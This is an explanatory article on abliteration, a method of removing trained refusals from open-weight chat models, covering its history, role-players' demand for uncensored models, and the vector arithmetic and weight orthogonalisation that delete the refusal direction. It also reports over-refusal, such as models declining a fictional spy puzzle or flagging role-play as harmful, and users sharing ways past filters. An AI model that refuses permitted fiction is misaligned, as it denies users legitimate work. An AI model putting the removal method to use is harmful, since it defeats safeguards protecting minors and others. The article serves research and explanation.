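# Abliteration: removing refusals from open-weight language models, and why role-players want it

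## Refusal in chat models and what an uncensored model is

Abliteration is a method of editing a chat model's weights so that the model largely stops refusing requests. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine what text the model produces. The method works only on open-weight models, whose developers have published their weights for anyone to download, run and change. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and Mistral's models are well-known examples. Abliteration dates from the spring of 2024. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and over 6,000 by May 2026, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Their users include security researchers, would-be criminals, and people who want to write fiction or role-play with a model but keep running into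 refusals.

### How a model learns to refuse

A chat model starts as a base model, which developers train on an enormous body of text only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). It continues text fluently but doesn't consistently answer questions. Given a question, a base model may well produce five more, since exam papers list questions one after another.

Developers turn a base model into a chat model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples. Each example pairs an instruction with the reply the developers want, and the training shifts the weights slightly to make that reply more likely. The model picks up whatever the replies have in common, so if some of them decline the request, it learns to decline too. Eric Hartford, a developer who makes models for hobbyists, explained in *Uncensored Models* how this happened to the early open chat models.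 Most of their instruction data, he wrote, came from asking ChatGPT for answers, and ChatGPT had already learned to refuse. Its refusals went into the data, and the new models learned from them when to refuse and in what words.

One of Hartford's examples comes from the training data of a model called WizardLM. The task is a word puzzle with a fictional setting, in which the model plays a spy who must hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in the last letters of a list of quotations about success. In the recorded reply, the assistant declines because an AI assistant cannot help with illegal or unethical activities, "including espionage". Researchers call the refusal of an acceptable request over-refusal. A model trained on enough such pairs learns to treat fiction about a crime much like a request for help committing one.

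Most developers then train the model on preferences. People, or sometimes another model, compare two replies to the same request and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these judgements to train a separate reward model, which scores replies, and then train the chat model to produce replies that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and uses the pairs to adjust the chat model's weights directly, making the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. If the raters preferred a polite refusal to a set of bomb-making instructions, both procedures make refusal more likely for similar requests. DPO can also train refusal away if the compliant reply in each pair is marked as the better one.

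This training makes a refusal the most likely continuation of certain requests, but it does not write an explicit rule into the model. The boundary between what the model refuses and what it answers is only as clear as the training examples. As a result, models answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones, and both are common complaints.

### Why anyone who holds the weights can change this

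Fine-tuning can remove refusals as well as add them, and it has become cheap. Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs much less because it freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. It replaces a large weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices learned in training. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds nearly 17 million numbers, while B and A at width 16 hold about 131,000 between them. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that used LoRA to remove most of the safety training from a model with 70 billion weights for under $200. It also cites a team that needed 100 hand-picked examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card to make Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe prompt it had previously refused.

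Abliteration needs no examples of the desired replies, because it acts on the model's internal workings. Nearly all current chat models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model carries a running vector, a list of thousands of numbers. Each layer takes in this vector, x, computes f(x) from it, and passes on x + f(x). Researchers call the running vector the residual stream and its values on a particular text the activations. The vector can be pictured as an arrow in a space of thousands of dimensions. Some properties of a text correspond to a direction in that space, and the arrow leans further that way when the property is present. The refusal direction is the direction along which activations on refused and accepted requests differ on average. The original form of abliteration changes the model's weights to prevent every layer from adding anything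 to the vector along this direction.

Both routes need the weights themselves. A customer of a hosted service such as ChatGPT can only exchange text with the model, so the most they can attempt is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to answer what it would normally refuse. Sokhansanj distinguishes sharply between jailbreaks and altered models. A jailbreak takes skill to write, and the provider can patch the weakness once it notices. An altered model and all its copies stay altered, and no provider is in a position to notice. Developers also have no dependable way to lock the weights before release. A team led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit group FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and could tamper with all of them, as the university announced in *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

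### Trained refusals and outside filters

A hosted service can also block a request without relying on the model's weights. Many services run a separate classifier, a smaller program that reads the user's message before the model receives it, or the reply before the user does, and blocks whatever it flags. To the user, this can look the same as a refusal by the model. But the filter is part of the service and isn't included when someone downloads the model, so a person who runs Llama at home encounters only the refusals that Meta trained into the weights. A company that hosts an abliterated model can still put a filter in front of it, and abliteration does nothing to get a message past that filter. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by a security research company, counts as "uncensoring" only what targets the trained refusals and leaves out external filters.

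A model may also fail to produce what a user asks for because it never learned the material. The pseudonymous developer FailSpy, who gave abliteration its name, distinguished between teaching a model to withhold something and never teaching it the thing at all. For example, FailSpy reported that Microsoft's Phi-3, which was trained on carefully selected text, stopped refusing after the edit but still could not produce the content on some subjects, whereas Llama could. This is one developer's impression, not a measurement, but it fits what the edit does, which is to remove refusals without adding knowledge.

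### Role-play with a language model

In role-play, a user and a model take turns writing a story, each speaking and acting for one or more characters. Before the user's first message, the software gives the model a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions. For role-play, these usually include a character card, which gives the name, history and way of talking of the character the model will play, and the situation in which the story opens. For example, the card might describe an innkeeper in a besieged town who has hidden her grain. The user writes a few lines in which a hungry soldier comes in and asks about the cellar, and the model writes the innkeeper's lie. The user then has the soldier threaten her, and the model writes her response. At each turn, the model receives the card and the story so far as one long text and continues it.

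When the model refuses, it stops writing as the innkeeper and writes as the AI assistant from its fine-tuning examples, apologizing that it cannot depict threats of violence. The card instructs the model to write as the innkeeper, but fine-tuning has made the assistant's voice likely too, and on some turns the model reverts to it. Users can add instructions to the system prompt to make this less likely, but these take up part of the limited text that a model can read at once, and they do not always work. Role-play also resembles an attack. Sokhansanj lists role-playing scenarios among the standard jailbreaking techniques, so a developer who trains a model to resist jailbreaks has some reason to make it more likely to refuse requests framed as fiction.

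### What "uncensored" means

Hobbyists call a model "uncensored" when someone has removed or reduced its trained refusals, by any method. People who study the misuse of these models also use harsher terms. 10a Labs introduces them as "safety-stripped" models, though it uses "uncensored" in its report's title and through most of the text. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, calls them "stripped models". Both terms carry a judgement, since "uncensored" implies that the refusals kept adults from reading what they are entitled to read, and "stripped" implies that the refusals were a necessary safeguard.

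The people who popularised the word "uncensored" held more balanced views than it suggests. Hartford thought it was clearly good that public chatbots resist dangerous questions, and he granted that OpenAI's training suited general purposes well. He objected to having no alternative. He argued that the refusals in the training data reflected American popular culture and one company's judgement, and that they hindered writing novels with evil characters. He also thought software running on his own computer should do as he asked. FailSpy defended the word more narrowly, on historical grounds. A censor was once an official who reviewed material and decided whether the public could see it, and FailSpy argued that a model does roughly the same job when it has information but has been trained to treat the person asking as untrustworthy.

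The label "uncensored" describes what a model's maker intended, and testing is needed to show how far the maker succeeded. The page for one of Hartford's models, Cognitive Computations' *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored*, warns that "An uncensored model has no guardrails" and makes users responsible for how they use it. The warning is sensible, but it overstates the change in behaviour. When Sokhansanj put unsafe requests to 20 modified models, they complied on average with 80.0% of them, against 19.2% for the unmodified models, so the modified models still did not comply with one request in five. FailSpy's claim was more modest. The *Llama-3-70B-Instruct-abliterated Model Card* cautions that the model may still refuse, misunderstand a request or lecture the user about ethics.

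### From Hartford's models to abliteration

Hartford released his first uncensored models in 2023, three sizes of WizardLM and one of a related model, Wizard-Vicuna. He made them by ordinary fine-tuning on instruction data after filtering out the refusals. Others had already done the same for a model named Vicuna, and he adapted their script, but his published account made the procedure easy to follow. For about a year, "uncensored" in practice meant a fine-tune of this kind.

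The alternative came out of research into how models work internally. On 27 April 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues posted *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a preview of work they had done in a training programme for alignment researchers. They had studied how chat models produce refusals and found that a single direction in the residual stream largely governed them. The full paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), covers 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. The finding led to a way to suppress refusals by arithmetic on the weights, with no further training.

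Hobbyists took it up within days. The hosting company Featherless dates FailSpy's edited version of Phi-3, *failspy/kappa-3-phi-abliterated* (2024), to 6 May, nine days after the preview. A page for FailSpy's edited Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated*, followed on 7 May, and the 70-billion-parameter model dates from around the same time. The names of these models already contained the new word "abliterated". FailSpy explained it on the card of a third version, which Featherless lists as *failspy/Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated-v3* (2024) and dates to 20 May. The card survives in Iambackup's re-upload, *Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated-v3*. The word combines "ablate", the researchers' term for removing a feature from a model, with "obliterated", and FailSpy coined it "particularly to differentiate the model from 'uncensored' fine-tunes". The distinction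 soon blurred, and a few lines earlier on the same card FailSpy calls the model "uncensored in the purest form I can manage".

Other hobbyists were then calling the technique "orthogonalization", after its main mathematical operation. The name "abliteration" reached a wide audience through Maxime Labonne's *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, a Hugging Face tutorial published on 13 June 2024 that credited both Arditi's group and FailSpy. Labonne described the Llama 3 chat models as "heavily censored", though he acknowledged that the refusals served to prevent misuse, and he demonstrated the edit on a model of his own. Researchers have since adopted the word too. Petrov (2026) credits it to FailSpy in the first sentence of *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*'s introduction. FailSpy had meant it only as a tag for a few models, and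 later wrote, "I didn't expect it to become the name for the method!"

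## Why role-players and fiction writers want models that do not refuse

Players of AI story games were objecting to content filters three years before anyone abliterated a model. In April 2021 the company Latitude added a filter to AI Dungeon, a text adventure that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, to catch sexual content involving children. Players protested that it also flagged innocent sentences, and that employees could read the private stories it flagged. Users of Character.AI and Replika later had similar disputes with those companies, and some of the same reasons are now given by people who run open-weight models at home.

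### Four complaints

Suppose the hungry soldier draws a knife in the story of the innkeeper and her hidden grain. In the simplest case, the model refuses to continue because the scene is violent. Users get the same refusal for scenes of cruelty or sex between adult characters.

The model may instead write the scene but add a note that violence solves nothing, or have the soldier say so. Both remind the user that an assistant is writing the scene. The evidence for this complaint is mostly anecdotal, though FailSpy thought the problem persistent enough to warn that even an abliterated Llama 3 might lecture the user.

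Sometimes the model continues the story without interruption but plays the soldier unconvincingly. The character card describes a patient, cruel man, yet he puts the knife away after one reproachful look.

A scene that worked well last month can also stop working because the company that hosts the model tightened a filter or replaced the model. The user has changed nothing but cannot get the old soldier character back.

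Abliteration targets outright refusal. Its effect on a model's tendency to preach or to write feeble villains is less certain, and it can't remove a hosted service's filter, which is separate from the model's weights.

### What people write

WildChat is a rare public record of what people ask chatbots for. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI collected it from April 2023 to May 2024 by offering two free chatbots, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to users who agreed to have their conversations published. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) used a language model to identify requests for fiction, broadly defined to include role-play and "what if" scenarios, in the opening exchanges of 573,453 English conversations. The model found such requests in 34% of them. Of the fiction, 49% was fanfiction and 27% was sexually explicit.

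The estimate of the explicit share is probably too low. The three researchers labelled a sample of 300 conversations by hand, and the model missed about three in ten of the explicit ones. About one in six of the conversations it labelled explicit were not. Correcting for both errors would raise the share to roughly a third of the fiction, though the correction is only rough because the sample is small.

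Two per cent of the people who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When the researchers counted only one conversation per user, fiction fell from 34% to 7.1% of the total. The chatbots didn't require an account, which may also have attracted people who wanted to test the limits. The labels describe only requests, so they show that many people wanted explicit fiction from ChatGPT, but not how often ChatGPT refused.

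A far larger study, *State of AI* (2025), covers open-weight models directly. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues worked with the investment firm a16z to analyse records of more than 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, a company that passes its customers' requests on to hundreds of models. They put role-play at about 52% of the text that open-weight models handled there, well ahead of programming at 15 to 20%. They never saw the text itself. OpenRouter had run a Google classifier on a random sample of about 0.25% of prompts, using at most the first 1,000 characters of each. The prompts came from customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount. The category data cover May to November 2025, and "role-play" includes role-playing games, adult content and creative dialogue.

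The 52% figure is evidence of demand for role-play on open-weight models, but not for abliteration, because unedited models handled much of the traffic. DeepSeek's models processed the most text of any open-weight family on OpenRouter, and role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of it. The ten developers with the most open-weight traffic include Meta, Mistral, Google and OpenAI, but no well-known publisher of uncensored models. Closed models, which customers cannot edit, still handled 42% of role-play in late 2025, down from about 70% in May.

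Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that role-players like open models because content filters often constrain them less. That is plausible, but open models are also cheap, and role-play is at the cheap end of OpenRouter's market, so the records cannot separate the two motives. The records also leave out everyone who runs a model on their own computer, as many users of abliterated models do. The study therefore cannot measure the demand for uncensored models.

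Character.AI offers better evidence of what role-players look for in a story. Its users write and share descriptions of characters, and other users chat with those characters. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) collected 5.76 million of these descriptions and closely studied 1,468 of the most popular and 1,000 drawn at random. Among the popular ones, 63% set up an intimate relationship with the user, 26% gave one side power over the other, such as a boss over an assistant, and 22% involved violence or abuse. In 18%, one partner was obsessively attached to the other. Organised crime appeared in 8%, and a character called "Mafia Boss Fling" had exchanged nearly 134 million messages with users.

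These themes are common in romantic and gothic fiction, and the researchers note that the descriptions of violence were not especially graphic. A character description shows only what its author wanted from the character, and chats may have gone differently. Still, a model that avoided threats, jealousy and unequal relationships would be little use for a large share of the most popular stories on the site.

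### Refusals and cut-off scenes

Kieserman and colleagues also read 2,078 Reddit posts, most of them from communities devoted to Character.AI. Some users complained that characters turned sexual uninvited, but far more complained that they were not sexual enough. The company's filter could stop a reply halfway through, sometimes at the climax of a scene, and one user reported that within a few days it had begun to block even cuddling and kissing. Others found the filter inconsistent because characters could still make degrading remarks about women or disabled people. Users shared ways to get past the filter and congratulated each other on the results.

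People who post on Reddit about an app are more likely than others to have a grievance, so the posts are better evidence of what users complain about than of how often they complain. The complaints are also about a filter separate from the model, which a user can avoid by downloading any model, whether or not its refusals have been removed.

Software that looks for harmful text has particular trouble with fiction, since a story can contain any crime. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of how people use its model Claude. The company's classifiers identified groups of Dungeons & Dragons role-play but frequently labelled the conversations as harmful. Chat models often make the same mistake when they refuse harmless requests.

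Short replies and incoherent long stories also spoil immersion, and removing refusals fixes neither. Gupta and colleagues name guardrails against explicit content as one cause of lost immersion, but they give more weight to length. The chatbots' replies averaged 385 words, whereas Harry Potter fanfiction averages about 20,000. The models also had trouble keeping a long story coherent.

### Villains who do not convince

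The complaint about feeble villains has had the most careful testing. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, assembled 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels: paragons such as Jean Valjean, flawed but good people, egoists, and villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. They gave each model a character's profile and a scene, and told it to perform as an expert actor. A second model then listed every lapse from the profile and rated its severity from 1 to 5. The score for a character was

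S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T,

where D is the sum of the ratings, M the single worst one, and T the number of turns the character spoke. The last term offsets the extra chances for error in a longer scene.

Averaged over all the models, scores fell from 3.21 for paragons to 3.14 for flawed characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between flawed characters and egoists, and very little between egoists and villains. This pattern is odd if refusal is the cause, because a model has far more reason to refuse a murderer's lines than a merely selfish character's.

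Yi and colleagues blame safety training in general rather than refusal. They argue that it teaches models to be honest and helpful, which makes liars and egoists hard to play. They instructed the models to act partly so that they could distinguish weak acting from unwillingness, but the main text doesn't report the number of refusals.

Yi and colleagues found that models often replaced manipulation with plain aggression, so "too mild" does not quite describe the failure either. In one scene, a scheming fairy queen, Maeve, tries to talk her way into the tower of a suspicious king, Erawan. The open-weight model GLM-4.6 wrote a contest of veiled remarks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the queen snarl insults while the king threatened to send her back in pieces. Claude's version is, if anything, more violent, but neither character is scheming any more.

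Yi and colleagues have weaker evidence that safety training causes the problem than that the problem exists. They point out that Claude models rank near the top for general chat but only 10th to 16th of 18 for villains, and that Anthropic is known for strict safety training. But two models from other companies, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max, ranked below every Claude model. The results for individual traits are also mixed. The average penalty for lapses was higher for negative traits (3.41) than for positive ones (3.16), yet the penalty was 3.43 for "loyal" in paragons and only 3.33 for "cruel" in villains. Villains also make up only 2.6% of characters in the collection of scenes the researchers used, and models may simply have had fewer good examples to learn from.

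*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes a more informative comparison, between the same model before and after preference training. The researchers first had five open-weight models play 211 characters, about half of them immoral, using profiles of similar length and detail. In scenes with several characters, mostly immoral casts scored 5.9 to 9.2 points lower, on a scale where most averages were between 19 and 45. Scores differed little between famous and newly invented characters, or between profiles written as forms and those written as prose.

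They then compared two published versions of one model, OLMo 3.1, from before and after its training with DPO. The gap between moral and immoral characters grew from 4.5 to 7.6 points. The change was sharpest in fidelity to the profile, where scores for moral characters rose slightly, from 15.9 to 16.7, and scores for immoral ones fell by almost half, from 13.4 to 7.0. Preference training can evidently make a model worse at playing immoral characters. But this is one family of models, and a smaller gap existed before DPO. Some of the gap may come from the earlier fine-tuning, or from the difficulty of writing manipulation and cruelty well. DPO also did not make the immoral characters' scenes worse overall, because better storytelling more than made up for the lost fidelity.

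The losses were greatest for the parts of a profile that describe a character's goals and moral beliefs. Models could play a villain as outgoing or anxious, but they did not keep to his goals.

Jun and colleagues could recover much of this without changing the weights. For each word, they ran the model twice, once with the full profile and once with a version that left out the immoral parts, and compared how strongly it favoured each possible next word. Then they exaggerated the difference:

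adjusted score = full + α(full − cleaned).

Setting α to 1 doubled the boost that the immoral parts of the profile gave to any word. Fidelity for immoral characters rose from 6.4 to 14.4 in a small Qwen model and from 15.8 to 24.4 in a Mistral model. An instruction to stay in character helped much less.

The models could already write these characters, and they did so once the dark parts of the profile were given more weight, without having any refusals removed. A user whose villains are too soft may have a problem that abliteration was not designed to fix.

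### When the provider changes the model

Posts about Character.AI often describe characters changing for the worse. One user said that a favourite character, once adventurous and magical, had become passive and forgetful. Users generally blamed tighter filtering for such changes. Kieserman and colleagues confirm that the company has, over several years, restricted what its characters may write, but users were guessing that the filter also made the characters duller. The company may have changed the underlying model as well, and users had no way to check.

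The best-known case is Replika, an app that gives each user one lasting companion. In early 2023 its maker stopped the companions from engaging in erotic role-play. Blake and colleagues recall that users said their companions had been given a "lobotomy". They compare this to the later backlash when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and argue that companies could have foreseen the harm in both cases. The removal of erotic content explains only part of this anger. People had also grown attached to a particular manner of writing, which disappeared without their consent.

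Heavy users' habits help explain why a model's behavior matters so much to them. In the WildChat data, the most prolific writer began nearly the same fan-fiction scene thousands of times over several months. Gupta and colleagues estimate that people with at least two fiction conversations repeated an earlier prompt exactly or nearly so about 42% of the time, and that the busiest 2% did so 69% of the time. Someone who returns to one story for months will notice when the model changes, even if the new one does better on every general test.

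### Reasons to run a model at home

A downloaded model changes only if its owner changes it. This is one of several reasons people gave on r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit community for running models on one's own hardware. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) sorted the subreddit's posts from March 2023 to January 2025 by topic and analysed 134 of the most discussed, with 2,270 comments. One researcher labelled the arguments.

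Censorship was a fairly small theme, with 34 entries in the tally against 144 for cost and 129 for privacy. In 26 of the 34, members said models should not be censored, and in the other eight they said uncensored models reflect people more accurately. One member argued that blocking sexual text makes a model reason worse, because flirting and romance are part of how people behave. Others called the safety filters of commercial models paternalistic and compared a filtered model to a knife too dull to cut. Members used "uncensored" fine-tunes for horror stories and erotic role-play, among other things.

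Of the 42 entries on role-play, more than half were favorable. Some members defended erotic role-play as a safer outlet than pornography, and one woman preferred it because she found pornography too geared toward men. In nine entries, members credited sexual demand with driving technology forward. The seven objections were mostly about quality. A long-time role-player wrote that the pleasure came from making up a story with another human being, and that knowing the partner was a machine spoiled it.

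The tally shows that many people run models at home for reasons unrelated to refusals. It does not show how role-players rank their reasons, because the researchers chose these threads for their discussion of openness and adoption, not fiction.

Privacy came up most often in connection with work, such as program code and patients' records, but it matters for fiction too. A hosted service can store every scene, and erotic scenes may reveal more about a person than their searches do. WildChat removed names and addresses from the conversations it published, but other researchers still found personal details in them. People who run a model locally can keep their stories on their own computers.

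Running a model at home can save money, but only with heavy use. One member of r/LocalLLaMA estimated that processing eight billion tokens at home had cost $20 in electricity, against $400 from the cheapest online provider. Another calculated that a new laptop would have to run a small model nonstop for six years before it paid for itself at OpenAI's prices. Role-play uses many tokens because the model rereads the whole story at each turn. If every exchange adds 400 tokens, the model reads about two million tokens over a story of 100 exchanges. At 73 cents per million tokens, the median among OpenRouter's categories, that costs about $1.50. A person who writes for hours every day might recover the price of a graphics card, but an occasional writer will not.

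Local models are also harder to use. Members complained that the software was scattered and difficult to install, and they found that open models generally lagged behind commercial ones.

### The case for filters

Companies that offer role-play to the public have many young users. Blake and colleagues studied 4,172 members of Character.AI's official Discord group and found that half of the most engaged users were aged 13 to 17. Lawsuits have linked the suicides of two minors to role-play with AI characters. On 25 November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

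The characters are also often young. A fifth of the popular descriptions that Kieserman and colleagues studied were set in a school, and among those that gave an age, 21% included a character between 13 and 17. A filter on sexual content keeps adult material from children and stops the service from producing sexual scenes about minors, which was the original purpose of AI Dungeon's filter. When the filter cannot reliably distinguish those scenes from scenes between adults, it also blocks some that adult users want.

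Adult users need some protection too. People on Reddit described characters that made advances during stories about parents and children, and one posted a scene of sexual coercion with a warning to others who might find it traumatic. They had not asked for this content and thought the filter was too weak. The company's checks on what users could publish were also weak. The researchers reported a character whose description called him a paedophile, and it was still on the site several months later.

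This explains why a company that cannot be sure of its users' ages sets one strict rule for all of them, and why some of them will find the rule absurd. But it gives an adult writing alone at home little reason to accept the same limits.

### Does fiction need an uncensored model?

Most role-play and fiction does not need a model with its refusals removed. Nearly three quarters of the fiction requests in WildChat were not labelled explicit, and people made them to ChatGPT with its refusals in place. Role-playing games made up nearly 60% of the role-play that OpenRouter handled, while adult content made up 15.4%. In tests by Yi and colleagues, the three models that played villains best were GLM-4.6, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2, all unmodified open-weight models.

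Even wicked characters rarely need text that a safety filter would flag. When Jun and colleagues strengthened the immoral side of their characters, a separate safety model flagged fewer than 0.7% of those characters' lines. But the test scenes were conversations between models, and a user who steers a story towards explicit or gruesome scenes would raise that figure.

The demand for uncensored models comes from a sizable minority of users. If explicit scenes make up a quarter to a third of requests for fiction, a model that will not write them fails many of its most active users. These figures do not show how many of those users need an edited model, since some unedited models write adult scenes and the usage studies did not measure refusals.

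Even a low refusal rate can do a lot of damage to a long story. If a model refused one turn in a hundred at random, a hundred-turn story would have a 63% chance of at least one refusal. Real refusals tend to fall on the most violent or intimate turns rather than at random, and the user may have spent the whole evening leading up to one of those turns.

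## How abliteration finds the refusal direction and removes it

Arditi and colleagues set out to learn how a chat model produces a refusal, not to stop models from refusing. They first looked for a "refusal circuit", a set of individual components that together make the model refuse a harmful request. They found a rough outline of one but learned little from it. They later thought this made sense, because fine-tuning seems to change a model's weights only slightly and to nudge its activations rather than create new mechanisms. So they stopped tracing components and looked for a single property of the residual stream that determines whether the model refuses.

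### Finding the direction

The method starts with two sets of requests, one harmful and one harmless. The researchers run the model on each request and record the residual stream at the end of it, just before the model writes the first word of its reply. They average the recordings from the harmful requests to get a vector μ and those from the harmless requests to get a vector ν. The refusal direction is the difference in means:

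r = μ − ν.

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common, such as being written in English or coming at the end of a user's message. It keeps every average difference between them, including accidental ones from how the requests were chosen. If the harmful requests all happened to be longer, r would point partly towards length.

Real activations are lists of thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the harmful mean is (4, 5, 1) and the harmless mean is (1, 1, 1). Then r = (3, 4, 0). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing by 5 gives r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), a vector of length 1 that points the same way.

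Multiplying the matching entries of an activation x and r̂ and adding the results gives the component of x along r̂, written r̂ᵀx. It measures how far x extends in that direction. The harmful mean has a component of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4, and the harmless mean has one of 1.4.

In a real model, each layer gives a slightly different r. Arditi and colleagues tested these candidates on requests they had set aside and kept the one that suppressed refusals best. In the published paper, they also required that adding the direction cause refusals and that removing it leave the model's predictions on harmless requests nearly unchanged. They then used the chosen direction for the whole model.

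Little of this was new in 2024. Researchers had already used the same subtraction to find directions for many other concepts, and one group had extracted a refusal direction from Llama 2. Steering the model along that direction changed its multiple-choice answers but did not reliably stop it from refusing in ordinary conversation. Andy Arditi, who discovered the effect of removing the direction, described the main advance as an edit that consistently stops refusals while keeping the model's text coherent.

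### Removing it from the activations

Directional ablation sets the component along r̂ to zero:

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The component r̂ᵀx is a single number, and multiplying it by r̂ gives a vector of that length along the refusal direction. The formula then subtracts this vector from x. For the activation (2, 6, 1), the component is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6. Six times r̂ is (3.6, 4.8, 0), and subtracting it leaves (−1.6, 1.2, 1), whose component along the refusal direction is zero.

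The researchers removed the refusal direction at every token and layer, each time a part of the model added to the residual stream, so that later layers could not put the direction back. Arditi later said that only a narrow range of layers matters, and that the team ablated everywhere because it was simpler.

A cruder edit would subtract r from every activation. This would turn the harmful mean into (1, 1, 1), the same as the harmless mean. But the edit applies to all text, so it would also turn the harmless mean into (−2, −3, 1), changing its component along r from 1.4 to −3.6. Arditi reported that when the team tried subtracting the direction at particular layers, they could not consistently stop refusals and keep the text coherent. Ablation is gentler because it removes only as much of the direction as each activation contains. Arditi's tentative explanation was that some features, such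 as how positive a text is, come in degrees and can go below zero, while refusal is more like an on-off switch.

Ablation still changes how the model processes ordinary text. The harmless and harmful means differed only along r, so both become (0.16, −0.12, 1). This stops the refusals because, on average, the two kinds of request now look alike at this point in the model. But the later layers learned in training to work with harmless requests whose component along r was about 1.4, and they now receive 0. An edited model therefore computes its reply to a request for a pie recipe, or for the innkeeper's next line, from a slightly different vector than before.

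Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, objected to exactly this. Zero is an arbitrary choice, they argued, because typical activations are often far from it and a component of zero does not generally mean that a behaviour is absent. Their correction restores the amount found in harmless requests:

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx + r̂r̂ᵀν.

In the example, it adds back 1.4 × r̂, or (0.84, 1.12, 0). The harmless mean returns to (1, 1, 1), and the harmful mean moves to the same point. The activation (2, 6, 1) becomes (−0.76, 2.32, 1).

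How much the correction matters depends on the model. Marshall and colleagues tested their method on ten models, and the clearest case was a version of RWKV, a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Plain ablation reduced its output to a jumble of digits and word fragments, but with the correction, it wrote normal sentences. They found that the same ablation had a much milder effect on Llama 2. In the transformers that Arditi's group studied, the shift was evidently small enough for the models to keep working.

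### Moving the edit into the weights

Directional ablation happens while the model runs, so everyone who wants the effect needs software that performs it. Editing the weights is more convenient because it produces a model file that people can share and run like any other.

Each layer of a transformer has two parts, one that moves information between tokens (attention) and one that processes each token separately (the MLP). Both finish by multiplying some internal vector h by a weight matrix W and adding the result, Wh, to the residual stream. Weight orthogonalisation replaces W with

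W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW.

This is the ablation formula with the matrix W in place of the activation. It removes each column's component along r̂.

Removing the refusal direction from the output Wh is equivalent to removing it from the weights W beforehand, because matrix multiplication allows regrouping: Wh − r̂r̂ᵀ(Wh) = (W − r̂r̂ᵀW)h = W′h.

We can check this with the numbers from the example. Let W have two columns, (2, 6, 1) and (1, 1, 1), and let h be (1, 1), so that the output is the sum of the columns, (3, 7, 2). Its component along r̂ is 7.4, and ablating it leaves (−1.44, 1.08, 2). If we instead remove the r̂ component from each column first, the columns become (−1.6, 1.2, 1) and (0.16, −0.12, 1), and their sum is again (−1.44, 1.08, 2).

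At any point, the residual stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the attention and MLP layers so far. If none of these has a component along r̂, their sum cannot have one either. Arditi and colleagues edited every matrix that writes to the stream, including the one that supplies the initial vectors, because any matrix they left out could have added the direction back.

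Arditi and colleagues call this a "rank-one" edit in their abstract because the change to each matrix is the product of a single column, r̂, and a single row, r̂ᵀW. A LoRA add-on of rank 1 has the same form. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, about 8,000 numbers describe the whole change.

Arditi and colleagues considered whether publishing such a simple procedure was responsible. They concluded that it added no new risk, because people could already remove refusals by cheap fine-tuning and the developers of all the models in the study had also released base models without safety training.

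The equivalence holds only if each part's output goes straight into the residual stream. Gemma 2 and 4 and OLMo 2 and 3.1 first rescale each entry of the output by its own learned factor. If the factors were 1, 2 and 1, the cleaned vector (−1.6, 1.2, 1) would become (−1.6, 2.4, 1), whose component along r̂ is 0.96 instead of 0. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), which compares newer models with their predecessors, therefore describes direction-based edits on such models as incomplete. It also tests a version that corrects for the rescaling.

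### Does the direction cause refusal?

A model's activations may differ between harmful and harmless requests even if something else causes it to refuse. In an earlier experiment with the model Vicuna 13B, directions in the activations distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones with about 90% accuracy. Adding jailbreak text made the model comply, but the accuracy stayed the same, so the model still represented the requests as harmful even though it no longer refused them.

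Arditi and colleagues tested two predictions. If refusal depends on the direction, removing it should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

Either result alone could be explained another way. Removing the direction might stop refusals only because it damages the model, since a model that can't form sentences can't write a refusal. Adding the direction might cause refusals even if it were only one of several mechanisms that produce them, in which case removing it would have little effect.

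Arditi had already run into the second problem. In an earlier project, *Refusal mechanisms: initial experiments with Llama-2-7b-chat*, he and his collaborators identified a small set of attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of a layer. Altering the output of these heads made the model refuse harmless requests. But when they disabled the same heads on a harmful request, or replaced their output with output from a harmless one, the model still refused strongly. Arditi concluded that the heads were sufficient for refusal but not necessary.

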